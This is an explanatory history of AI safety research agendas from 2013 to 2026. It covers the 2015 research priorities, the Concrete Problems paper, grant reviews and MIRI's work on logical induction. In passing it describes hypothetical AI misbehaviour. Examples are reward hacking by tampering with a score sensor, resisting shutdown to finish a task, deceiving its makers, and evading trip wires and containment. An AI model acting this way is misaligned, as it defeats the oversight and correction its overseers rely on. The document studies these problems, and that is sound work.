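The open letter that followed the Puerto Rico conference was so general that hardly anybody could object to it. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2016), a longer document first published in *AI Magazine* in 2015, gave the detail. People at the conference contributed to the draft, and commenters included Hassabis and Dietterich. More than 8,000 people had signed the letter by the time the document appeared in the magazine.

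Russell and his co-authors divided their examples into short-term and long-term priorities. Many of the short-term ones had nothing to do with programming. They wanted economists to forecast the order in which machines would take over jobs, and to study how people fare when they don't need to work, as with the aristocrats of antiquity or many citizens of Qatar today. Lawyers could work on who should pay when a driverless car crashes. If such cars halved the roughly 40,000 yearly deaths on American roads, the makers might face 20,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths rather than thanks for the lives saved. Other questions were about how to protect privacy and whether an army could use weapons that choose their own targets without breaking the laws of war.

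The short-term work for computer scientists came under four headings:

- Verification means proving that a system meets its specification ("Did I build the system right?"). The example was seL4, the core of an operating system, for which programmers had a mathematical proof that ruled out crashes and unsafe operations.
- Validity means making sure that a system that meets its specification doesn't also do something unwanted ("Did I build the right system?"). A robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to pick up as much dirt as possible may empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again and again.
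- Security means stopping outsiders from manipulating the system. The authors hoped that better-designed hardware and software would prevent flaws like Heartbleed, a bug that had recently let attackers read the memory of many web servers.
- Control means that people can still step in after the system has started running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"). For example, a car that drives itself needs a safe way to hand over to a human driver.

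Verifying an AI system means proving that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A verified system can still lack validity, because φ may be false or ψ may be the wrong requirement. Suppose engineers prove that a delivery robot will never hit anyone as long as nobody nearby moves faster than a running adult. The proof doesn't cover a child cycling round the corner faster than that, because φ is then false. The robot might also satisfy ψ by never leaving the depot. No further proof can show that the engineers chose the right requirement, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against.

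The long-term part concerned AI that could surpass people at most intellectual tasks. Russell and colleagues justified it by comparison with home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house will probably not burn down. They used the same four headings. Verification now included systems that rewrite themselves many times. Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes verifying such systems difficult, because a program cannot straightforwardly prove that a successor using the same logic will reason correctly. MIRI's technical agenda also dealt with this problem. Validity included the problem of giving a machine human values. Nobody could write even a single body of law as a formula for scoring outcomes, so Russell and colleagues suggested that the machine might learn values instead, for instance by inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches what somebody does and infers what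 they want.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) proposed, under security, "containers" that would hold an AI whose behaviour might be harmful outside. Under control, it described a problem with switching a machine off. A system that picks the best way to finish a task has a reason to avoid being shut down, since it can't finish the task if it is off. A system without this tendency is called "corrigible", and the paper said that work on designing one looked tractable. It also listed research on whether an intelligence explosion was possible.

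### Which of the 2015 priorities pass

Verifying ordinary software passes the test easily. The specification is exact, programmers already have tools for writing the proofs, and a program checks each step. The handover from car to driver also passes, because researchers can put people in a driving simulator, sound an alarm at different moments and count the crashes. Verifying a system that learns is much harder. Russell and colleagues wrote that the existing guarantees mostly covered unrealistically simple settings and needed enormous amounts of data even there. But a researcher could still try to improve those guarantees and would know if the attempt had worked.

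Forecasting which jobs will disappear passes the test, though an economist may wait ten years to learn how good the forecast was. The liability question is precise enough, but the method is legal argument, and the sign of progress is that courts or legislatures adopt the answer. Legal scholars normally work this way, though a computer scientist might not call it research.

Validity works poorly as a general heading because "make sure it does nothing unwanted" states a goal without identifying a specific problem to work on. The vacuum cleaner example is more manageable, since engineers can reward the machine for a clean floor instead of for dirt collected and test whether that stops it from exploiting the reward.

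Among the long-term entries, self-modifying systems pass more clearly than one might expect. The obstacle is mathematical, so mathematicians can work on it with pencil and paper, and a theorem is a clear sign of progress, even if it doesn't apply to the AI that somebody eventually builds. Inverse reinforcement learning passes too, which is awkward for Ng, because he and Russell had published algorithms for it in 2000. He was interested in it as a way for machines to learn skills from examples and may not have thought of it as safety work, but he had helped invent one of the methods that the priorities proposed for the problem he didn't know how to work on. The priorities did not change his mind, and he kept making the Mars comparison.

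Research on containers only partly passes the test. A team can build a container and see whether a program gets out, but success with today's program is weak evidence that the container would hold a smarter one. Research on the intelligence explosion failed the test in 2015. The panel of AI experts that met in 2008 and 2009 had recommended more work to define the term better, and Russell and colleagues could do little more than repeat the recommendation.

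So the objection that there were no research directions was already wrong as a universal claim, though it remained true of some of the questions that worried people most. It was also hard to tell which entries mattered. Karnofsky's staff called the agenda "very broad, and open to multiple possible interpretations", and a young researcher who wanted to start right away would have had much the same problem.

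### The cleaning robot

Seventeen months after the Puerto Rico conference, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a more specific research agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). They picked five problems that they considered "ready for experimentation today" and suggested first experiments for each. The paper was about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They wrote that people could discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios about superintelligence, and that such scenarios could lead to imprecise speculation.

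"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) had as its first author Dario Amodei, who had doubted in 2011 that ideas such as "friendly AI" would apply to whatever people eventually built. He had since become more involved, advising Karnofsky's staff for several years while working for part of that time at Baidu, where Ng was chief scientist. But the paper is consistent with his earlier doubt. It contains no theory of friendliness, and its problems are ones that he and his colleagues expected to see in the learning systems they were already building.

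They illustrated all five with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

| Problem | What the robot might do | A first experiment | Sign of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route | Have a program move a block through a room full of vases, with a new layout each time | It learns to go round the vases without a specific penalty for breaking them |
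| Avoiding reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | Give a program a way to distort its own view of its success | It does the real task anyway |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone, because people can't check every decision | Show a program its reward in only 10% of practice rounds | It learns nearly as well as with every reward |
| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket | Build a set of simulated worlds with many kinds of disaster | One design avoids the disasters in all of them |
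| Robustness to distributional shift | Wash the office pets with soap, never having met a pet | Train a speech recogniser on standard recordings and test it on noisy or accented speech | It knows when it is probably wrong |

Side effects show how hard it can be to state a problem. The simplest idea is to fine the robot for changing the room, so that its score becomes

reward − λ × d(s, s₀)

where s₀ is the room at the start, s is the room now, d is some measure of the difference between them and λ sets the size of the fine. A robot with this score would try to undo everybody else's changes too, and might take the cups off people's desks and put them back in the cupboard. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. But standing still isn't always harmless, for instance if the robot is halfway through lifting a heavy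 box. The measure d is also hard to choose, since a spinning fan is either always changing or always the same, depending on how the programmer describes it.

Distributional shift, where a system meets conditions unlike those it trained on, was at the other extreme, with decades of statistics behind it. One standard method gives each training example x a weight of

p*(x) / p₀(x)

where p₀ is how common such examples were in training and p* is how common they will be in use. If 10% of the training recordings were noisy but half of the real ones will be, each noisy recording counts five times and each clean one a little over half. The method breaks down if the two situations are too different. With one noisy recording in 10,000, each would count 5,000 times, and a few odd ones would decide everything. It also assumes that the same sound means the same words in both places. Amodei and colleagues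 pointed out that nobody can test this assumption from the new recordings alone, so the system might fail without anyone noticing.

Scalable oversight, safe exploration and distributional shift all pass the test. Side effects and reward hacking have a method and a sign of progress, but the problems are only loosely stated, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes its own ideas on these two as preliminary. I would not hold that against them, because people did useful experiments on heat long before they knew what heat was.

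### The first round of grants

In early 2015 the Future of Life Institute invited researchers to apply for part of Musk's gift. This roughly tested the objection that there were no research directions, because if nobody knew what to do, few people should have sent in credible plans. About 300 teams applied. According to Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015), on 1 July the Institute chose 37 of them, about one in eight, to share about $7 million over up to three years, an average of less than $200,000 each.

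Musk's money covered $6 million. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because, according to the reasons GiveWell published, a number of promising proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded. At that time, a lack of money limited the field more than a lack of ideas.

The winning projects covered much of the 2015 list. Dietterich got a grant to study how a learning system could recognize situations its designers had not foreseen. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University would work on robots that explain their decisions, and Heather Roff would study human control of weapons. Three teams would develop ways for machines to learn people's preferences by watching them, and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI would study superintelligent systems.

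The number of applications is weaker evidence than the projects themselves. Professors need money, and some would have linked their existing work to AI safety whatever they thought of the danger. Open Philanthropy's staff also found significantly fewer very strong proposals than the Institute's estimate had led them to expect. The organisers had told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and several strong teams dropped out between the two rounds. Perhaps partly for that reason, there was little on deep learning, the technique behind the systems people worry about today.

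### "Reasonable tractability"

In May 2016, Karnofsky rated AI risk on his three usual criteria. He called its importance extremely high, its neglectedness high and its tractability "reasonable", the lowest of the three ratings.

He had two reasons for no longer calling the work hopeless. First, he thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution had would arrive within 20 years, in which case the methods of the time might still be in use. Second, he had talked to more people about open technical problems and now thought there was a substantial amount of work worth doing however long the technology took. His own list included learning people's values, preventing a program from seizing control of its reward, and making systems more transparent, and in June he added a link to *Concrete Problems*. Solving such problems might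 make future AI safer directly or lead to something that did. Failing that, it would give people who cared about the risk something to practise on, which he thought hard to arrange without concrete technical problems.

Karnofsky's staff had asked 35 AI researchers to talk with them, and 25 did. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, though a few well-known researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. Most of the 25 seemed broadly supportive but had not spent much time on the question, so their support was only weak evidence that the work would succeed. Karnofsky still saw few "shovel-ready" grants, ones his staff could recommend without much investigation. His reservations still included the possibility that the whole effort was futile.

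A year later Open Philanthropy was a little more optimistic. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, told an audience of effective altruists that tractability "looks higher than it did before", because it had been easier than expected to find topics that interested both AI researchers and his organisation. He also reported a wide range of opinion among researchers. Some thought that making AI useful would solve the safety problems along the way. Others thought there were many unsolved problems on which nobody had any idea how to make progress. This was very like the no-directions objection, but they concluded that people should have started yesterday.

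These judges had ties to the work they were judging. Dewey had co-written the 2015 priorities and helped to run the grant round. Amodei and Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, were Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, and Amodei had helped to review the grant applications. Their co-author Paul Christiano held one of the grants. These ties would matter a great deal if the judges were asking people to trust a forecast, but they matter less for a list of research problems, because anyone with a computer could try the experiment with the vases.

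### Old work under a new name

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that it did not answer the original question, which was whether anybody could do something useful about a machine cleverer than people. The response was a list of things that engineers wanted anyway, such as software without bugs, cars that hand over control safely and speech recognisers that detect when they have misheard. On this view, the list showed that there was research to do, but not that the research would help with such a machine.

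Much of this is right. Russell and colleagues quoted a 1994 warning by Daniel Weld and Etzioni, who later became a sceptic, that society would reject autonomous programs without a credible way to make them safe. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged a sizeable literature on safe exploration and distributional shift, and thought that a good solution to scalable oversight would be useful for ordinary machine learning. Companies would presumably have paid for some of this work without help from people worried about superintelligence.

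Amodei and colleagues found less earlier work on reward hacking and side effects, and what existed on reward hacking was mostly theoretical. Several of the papers they cited came from MIRI and Bostrom's institute, where people had worried for years about machines that seize control of their own rewards. Here the relabelling went the other way, as Amodei and colleagues restated a philosopher's worry about superintelligence as a problem for an office robot and suggested an experiment.

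Karnofsky's example has the same structure as the case of the robot that closes its eyes, but with more at stake. It involves a program like DeepMind's Atari player, which learns to get the highest score it can. If a much more capable program could act outside the game, it might get the maximum score by altering the sensor that reports the score, and then stop anyone from changing the sensor back.

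People still dispute whether a cure for the robot would also work on the stronger program. Karnofsky noted that the dangerous version of a problem might appear only in a sophisticated system, after it had passed every test. Amodei and colleagues similarly admitted that a sufficiently capable program might recognise a "trip wire", a deliberate weakness that raises an alarm if a program exploits it, and do its damage elsewhere. Anyone who thinks this likely has good reason to doubt that the early experiments would be relevant. But that is the obsolescence objection, which presupposes that there were experiments to do.

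Critics have also called the list too narrow. Raji and Dobbe's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five problems with real failures. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers had a way to review their drivers' behaviour but rarely used it, so the crash was not simply a case of missing supervision, and American investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In Florida in 2016, a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that it had not distinguished from the sky. The driver could have taken over at any time, but had come to rely on the system and did not react.

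These cases show that a perfect off-switch is useless if nobody is ready to press it, and that the habits of companies and drivers need study too. Raji and Dobbe's broader conclusion, that technical malfunctions are hardly ever the reported cause, rests on a few cases they chose themselves. They did not test reward hacking or distributional shift, and an autopilot that mistakes a truck for the sky looks like a fair example of distributional shift.

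### The list in 2026

Reward hacking has become one of the most active subjects in AI safety, and was one of the ten kinds of misbehaviour that Chen's team studied. Scalable oversight is now its own field, which includes the Anthropic experiment in which a weak model taught a stronger one. Distributional shift is now mostly studied as part of robustness. The safety chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still begins with the cleaning robot, but then moves on to a 2022 list that puts robustness alongside monitoring, alignment and the safety of the wider system around the AI.

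The other two of the five get less attention. Researchers wrote several papers on penalties for side effects in the years after 2016, but companies make little use of these penalties when training language models. Safe exploration is still mainly a subject for people who work with robots and other machines that can break things, though interest may revive now that AI agents act on real computers.

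People are also working on much of the 2015 list. Economists study the effect of AI on jobs, and diplomats are still arguing about what human control of weapons means. Programmers prove much more software correct than they used to, but nobody can prove much about the behaviour of a large neural network. Researchers can now measure corrigibility by testing whether language models resist being shut down. Containment became a practical concern once agents could break into other companies' computers. Nobody could properly define the question of an intelligence explosion in 2015, but at least one part of it now passes the test, because people can measure how much AI speeds up AI research.

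Karnofsky saw few shovel-ready opportunities in 2016 and later joined Anthropic. Part of his 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, covers concrete shovel-ready projects.

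## Theory written before the systems existed

Amodei and colleagues picked problems that they could study in the machine learning systems of 2016. MIRI's researchers had instead wanted mathematics that would hold for any sufficiently advanced AI, however it worked, so that no later invention could make it obsolete.

### Why MIRI turned to mathematics

In early 2013 Muehlhauser moved MIRI's effort from strategy to technical research. On 27 October that year Karnofsky, Amodei and Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, met him and Yudkowsky to ask why. MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript. Karnofsky began by admitting that he often complained to Amodei and Steinhardt about MIRI's strategy without really knowing what it was.

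Muehlhauser said nobody else was going to do the technical work. He also thought that trying to design a safe system would teach lessons about strategy that people could not learn by reasoning alone, and that hard mathematical problems attracted smarter people and more interest from universities.

Yudkowsky had never had much hope of approaching some AGI project 30 years later with theorems that would make its machine safe. He thought safety had to be in the design from the start, so the theory was for builders who already cared about safety far more than anyone then working on AI. Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, compared this to autopilot software, which engineers design quite differently from programs that only have to be quick and cheap. He added that the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". So even he thought the most likely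 kind of AGI was not the kind the theory was for. The plan depended on a careful developer using a slower approach and still building AGI in time.

Most of the argument was about proof and testing. Steinhardt and Amodei thought that systems too complicated for formal proof needed statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky trusted those guarantees only while conditions stayed the same. If someone draws 1,000 good balls from a well-mixed barrel, the next one will very probably be good too, but an AI that has become much more capable is drawing from a different barrel. He imagined an AI that tries to produce smiles. It makes people happy 10,000 times because that is the only way it can get smiles, but once it can make smiling faces directly, it covers the world with them.

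Steinhardt and Amodei found this AI oddly stupid, since a machine that confused happiness with a smiley face would surely fail at much else before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that the machine would understand the difference, and that the programmers had misunderstood its goal. A capable AI will correct a false belief because it leads to failed predictions, but a bad goal doesn't cause failures of that kind. When Amodei suggested that an AI that worked would also tend to be safe, Yudkowsky replied that working was necessary for safety but not sufficient.

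Yudkowsky made a poor forecast, although his logic was sound. Steinhardt thought companies would have good commercial reasons to find ways for a machine to work out what its goals should be, though he knew of nobody doing it. Yudkowsky expected that still nobody would be doing it in 30 years. Within four years, researchers were training programs on people's preferences.

### The argument of the 2014 agenda

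Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, gave the full case for this research. It has three premises:

1. Nobody can yet say how an ideal system should reason and make decisions, even one with unlimited computing power.
2. Engineers need such an account before they can build a very capable AI and have good reason to think it safe.
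3. The account does not depend on how the AI works, so people can start on it before anyone knows how to build one.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrated this with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and chess moves do not. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly. It would list every possible move and every reply until the game ended, then work backwards from the final positions to the best first move. No computer can list that many moves, but programmers now had an ideal method to approximate. MIRI wanted an equivalent for general intelligence.

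The first premise was true, and critics mostly accepted it. The second is more doubtful, since people built sound bridges for centuries before anyone could calculate the forces in them. Soares and Fallenstein agreed that practice often comes first, but thought this too dangerous when a mistake could be catastrophic. They described an experiment in which a program that evolved circuits had to produce one that made a regular signal. The program instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Nobody would have thought to test for that. But the experimenters lacked knowledge of their own circuit board, which a theory of ideal reasoning would not have supplied.

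The third premise is true in a weak sense. Shannon's tree gives the best move in any chess position, but it doesn't predict which mistakes a particular player will make. Similarly, a theory could correctly describe how any AI ought to reason without explaining much about how a particular AI does reason. A commenter on the Less Wrong post *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the machines existed, and thought the two would have to develop together. In the commenter's experience, even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

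Soares and Fallenstein chose topics that few others were working on and where people could make progress immediately. They also wanted topics that nobody could safely leave to an AI, in answer to Karnofsky's argument about better tools. An AI with a reason to deceive its makers would be a poor choice to research how to prevent such deception.

MIRI settled on six topics. Two were how to design an AI that lets people correct its mistakes and how to teach it what people value. The other four, which MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", were how an AI should model a world that contains the AI itself, how it should make decisions, how it could trust a successor smarter than itself, and how it should reason about facts it has not had time to work out. MIRI made the most progress on the last of these, known as logical uncertainty.

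### What probability to give an unproved statement

If somebody asks you for the probability that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and you can't look it up or calculate it, the sensible answer is 10%. If a friend who has seen the digit tells you it is odd, the sensible answer rises to 20%.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow either answer. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then

P(A) ≤ P(B)

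where P is the probability a reasoner gives to each statement. In logic, a true mathematical statement follows from anything. So if the digit really is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and you must be as sure of the digit as you are that 1 + 1 = 2. If it isn't a 7, a similar argument forces you to 0%. The theory deals well with a coin that you haven't seen land, but it assumes that you have already worked out every consequence of what you know.

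No real reasoner has done that. An AI that writes a program has to guess what the program will do before running it, and an AI that plans to improve itself has to guess how its successor will behave.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treated the reasoner's probabilities as prices on a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. A slow but reliable prover announces new theorems every day. The traders are all the computer programs that run reasonably fast. The market meets what MIRI called the logical induction criterion if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

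Suppose the market keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for later and later digits of π. A trader that sells one share per digit collects 30 cents each time and pays out a dollar about one time in ten, so it gains about 20 cents a share on average. If it limits how many bets are unsettled at once, it can do this forever at little risk. Assuming no fast program can predict the digits better than chance, the market therefore fails the test unless its price approaches 10 cents.

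A trader doesn't have to understand the statements to profit. If a statement costs 40 cents and its opposite costs 50, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and be certain of getting a dollar. Traders like this push the market towards consistency.

The hardest case was a statement about the market itself, such as "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". No price is stable, because below 50 cents the statement is true and everyone wants to buy, while at 50 cents or above it is false and everyone wants to sell. Garrabrant and colleagues solved this by requiring traders to change their orders gradually as the price changes, which ensures that the orders balance at some price.

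They proved that a program can set prices that pass the test, and that any market that passes has many properties that philosophers and mathematicians had wanted in a good reasoner. Its probabilities settle down and end up consistent with one another. It learns patterns among theorems long before the prover reaches them. Its estimates of its own current probabilities become accurate, and it generally gives more weight to its future probabilities than to its present ones. Getting all of this from one simple condition was a real achievement, and MIRI (2016) called it serious progress on two or perhaps three of its big open problems.

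Garrabrant and colleagues said their program was not for practical use. It is far too slow, and it can't concentrate on a question that matters to its user. Almost all its good properties appear only in the long run, so a market with absurd prices for its first billion days could still pass the test. No program can calculate how long the long run is. If one could, people could wait that long, look at the price of any statement and learn whether it was provable, and logicians showed in the 1930s that no program can decide that in general.

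"Logical Induction" compared its method to an ideal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. Nobody can run either one, but the basic idea of Solomonoff's method, to consult many experts and reward the accurate ones, is now common in statistics. The paper expressed the hope that logical induction would also lead to practical methods.

### The outside reviews

Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research in 2016 while considering a grant. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about programs that reason about programs like themselves. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei) and one or two outsiders read each of the first four papers. The outsiders came from a group of seven computer science professors and a graduate student.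 The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, after a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

The reviewers found most of MIRI's work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for one paper on a program that checks proofs. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

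This was a serious review, but not all the reviewers were neutral. Amodei and Steinhardt had argued against MIRI's approach in 2013 and had since worked on a rival agenda. No outside reviewer assessed the result that MIRI valued most. Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers, and Open Philanthropy's staff did cite this as a reason to doubt their own verdict.

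MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If MIRI was right, an unfavorable review is only weak evidence about its progress, which makes the review less useful to both sides.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) accepted many of the criticisms. One reviewer had found gaps in a proof, and MIRI published corrections. Soares shared other reviewers' doubts that real AIs would reason by proving theorems, but explained that MIRI used logic because it was the best tool available for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7". He answered the complaint that the algorithms were absurdly slow by saying that the existing ideal methods could not run at all, so a slow one was progress.

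One reviewer wanted to know whether a particular system was behaving sensibly now, rather than what it would do given unlimited time, and preferred work like a recent fix for a popular learning method that made programs overconfident. Soares thought this was good research but that machine-learning researchers would do it without MIRI. He thought the real disagreement was about two other questions. MIRI believed it would be "very hard" to make a very capable AI safe without understanding how it reasons, and that basic research could "perhaps" change which kind of AI people built first.

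In 2017 Dewey assessed highly reliable agent design. He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that a mistake in designing an advanced AI could be catastrophic. But he could not find a case in which such a theory had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. He put the chance that the theory would apply to early advanced AI at about 25%, and thought it more promising to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

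Dewey's final estimate was a chance of about 10% that the theory would significantly help people build safe AI if researchers brought it to maturity. The overall probability of success is that figure multiplied by the chance that MIRI would get that far. If MIRI had a one in five chance, for example, the overall probability would be 2%. Dewey still thought that MIRI should continue at about its existing size, because few others would do the work and its researchers had been right early about the danger.

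Soares replied that early design decisions can cause trouble for decades. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programmers are still fixing the resulting security holes. Soares thought the work of Shannon and Bayes provided fairer examples of useful theory than those Dewey had considered.

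Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* announced a larger, three-year grant in October 2017. Its staff were still sceptical, but a leading machine-learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction had made them think it more plausible that MIRI's work would prove extremely valuable.

### MIRI's own verdicts

MIRI had already begun to broaden its research. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out a second agenda of eight research areas, this time about learning systems. In 2017 MIRI started new research directions that involved more programming, and the following year it stopped publishing most of its results for fear of speeding up AI. By the end of 2020 its leaders reported limited progress on those directions. Another ambitious project followed in 2020 and 2021. Some years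 later a MIRI employee, speaking personally, called it the right bet but said it had produced essentially nothing.

The same employee called the earlier theoretical work "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of what an agent is. A reader had asked which projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell, but the reply did not name any AI system that the work had made safer. Influencing discussion is worth something, but much less than the agenda was meant to achieve.

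*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* ranked policy first, communication second and research third. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It had become more doubtful that technical research would succeed in time unless policy gave researchers more years to work. MIRI's best-known work since then has been a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It also has a team that works on how governments could control AI.

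MIRI's leaders had always thought the problem was very hard, and they now thought the whole field, themselves included, was moving too slowly. They were not conceding that the theory had been a mistake.

### Too early, too slow or the wrong target

MIRI's theory was not premature in one sense, because people already had the means to do it. The mathematician I. J. Good had raised the problem of logical uncertainty by 1950, and MIRI's 2016 solution did not require a fast computer or a working AI.

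The theoretical work was slow. Logical induction appeared nearly two years after the agenda and less than a year before the transformer, and it was still far from anything an engineer could use. More researchers might have helped, and the decision not to fund them in 2016 kept the team small. But faster progress would have been valuable only if the finished theory had suited the machines people went on to build.

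It probably would not have, and Dewey's main doubt has held up well. Companies took roughly the route that Muehlhauser had called the fastest, and a theory of ideal reasoning has no more obvious place in a language model than a formula for scoring outcomes does. Models have also become good at guessing whether a mathematical statement is true, without anyone first giving them a definition of a good guess.

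Soares could answer that the companies chose the wrong approach. MIRI had said only that people would need its theory to make powerful AI safe, not to build it, and developers still understand only part of how their models reach their answers. If a much more capable model goes badly wrong for that reason, MIRI will have been right that a theory was needed. That would not show that people needed MIRI's theory in particular, because MIRI never got close to a design that anyone could have built instead.

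The two topics that were not about ideal reasoning, teaching machines human values and keeping them correctable, did better. Dewey noted in 2017 that Russell's group at Berkeley was already working on both. Yudkowsky had told Open Philanthropy's staff that the work was useful mainly because it stated problems clearly enough for people to see that they were open. His example was the off-switch. An AI may try to stop people from using the switch, but an AI that gains by being switched off will press it itself. Armstrong had proposed a way to make an AI indifferent to being switched off. It failed, but anyone who had read it knew better than to assume that the problem was easy. Researchers who run today's shutdown tests are working on the same question, though they make little use of the mathematics.

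## Which kinds of work gain from being done early

Researchers worked out logical induction in 2016, but it is hard to see what anyone gained from having it then rather than in 2030. Other kinds of work may be worth much more if people do them early. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord asked which work on AI safety it was too early for, instead of whether it was too early to work on AI safety at all. He was writing about existential risk in general, meaning threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, but AI was his main example.

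### Ord's five effects

Ord described five ways in which the value of an hour's work depends on when it is done. One of them, nearsightedness, is a reason to wait, and the other four are reasons to start early.

- Nearsightedness is the loss in value that work suffers when people do it long before they can see the shape of the problem. Someone might spend ten years on making self-improving AI safer, then learn that a different part of AI was the dangerous one, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway.
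- Course setting means finding out that an effort is heading in the wrong direction and turning it. Ord imagined a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it should be training generalists. The sooner it switches, the fewer people get the wrong training.
- Self-improvement is a lasting gain in the abilities of a person or an organisation that takes little effort to keep up. A degree is usually worth more at 20 than at 60 because there are more years in which to use it.
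- Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, for instance by recruiting people who will recruit others.
- Serial depth is the number of steps that must follow one another. Builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are.

Ord also guessed at the size of the effects, without offering a calculation. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that an hour spent on growth or on finding a better direction was worth ten times as much. If both comparisons are with an hour of well-timed research, an hour of recruiting in 2014 would have been worth over 100 times as much as an hour of specific research that year.

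His figure for growth is easier to check. He wrote that an early hour of movement building could produce a hundred extra hours of labour later. If a movement grows at a steady yearly rate g, one hour becomes

(1 + g)^t

hours after t years. To turn one hour into a hundred in 30 years, g has to be about 17%, and Ord did expect a young movement to manage double-digit growth. Money in a bank at 3% would buy only about two and a half hours by then. But a movement runs out of people who are easy to persuade, and Ord warned that very fast growth might change its values or make it collapse. Later recruits may also be less able or less committed than the first ones, so a hundred extra hours need not be worth a hundred times as much.

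He concluded that over the next decade people should do more course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave more of the research on specific risks to later decades. They should also build up resources such as money and political influence to spend on whatever turned out to matter. The best career advice might therefore shift over time from movement building to specialist technical work.

Ord concedes a great deal to the sceptics here. He expects early research to lose its value partly because later tools would make it easier, as Karnofsky argued, and because it might address the wrong problem, as Amodei argued. But Karnofsky had advised donors to save their money until there was an organisation worth funding, whereas Ord thought there was already plenty to do. His answer to Ng would be to put off the detailed technical work but start training people for it now.

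Ord conceded much less about building a field. The doubts about early research mostly don't apply to it, because people can switch to a new problem more easily than a finished theory can be adapted to one. Someone who thought AI risk was intractable rather than premature could still object, since a larger field is no use if there will never be useful work for it to do. Ord assumed that the problem would become clearer as it got closer.

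### When research should come early anyway

Ord allowed exceptions for early research that helped with course setting, self-improvement or growth. Such research might show whether a danger was credible and which part of it to study. It might make the subject respectable enough to attract academics, who would do far more research than the original group could. It could also help with fundraising, since he thought a movement would struggle to survive if its work stayed abstract for too long.

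One reader of the essay thought it still undervalued research. The reader argued that a movement that only talks about doing research will attract people who like to talk about it. Concrete work also teaches things that nobody can learn by theorizing, and people who put it off may lose interest or see their movement fall apart before they start.

Muehlhauser had already used similar arguments for MIRI's turn to mathematics in 2013. According to MIRI's published transcript, he also said MIRI had spent most of its history on strategy, community building and rationality training, and that other groups were now doing those things. So MIRI could move to research without the wider movement giving up on growth.

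Researchers can justify almost any project as an exception by saying that it will attract students. Ord's scheme is more useful if people choose projects for these effects instead of mentioning them afterwards. An experiment that any graduate student can try, like those in the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, then looks much better than a proof that a dozen people can follow. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* similarly argues that research aimed at an early arrival of powerful AI also builds a community that can turn to other problems if AI comes later.

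### Questions that can wait

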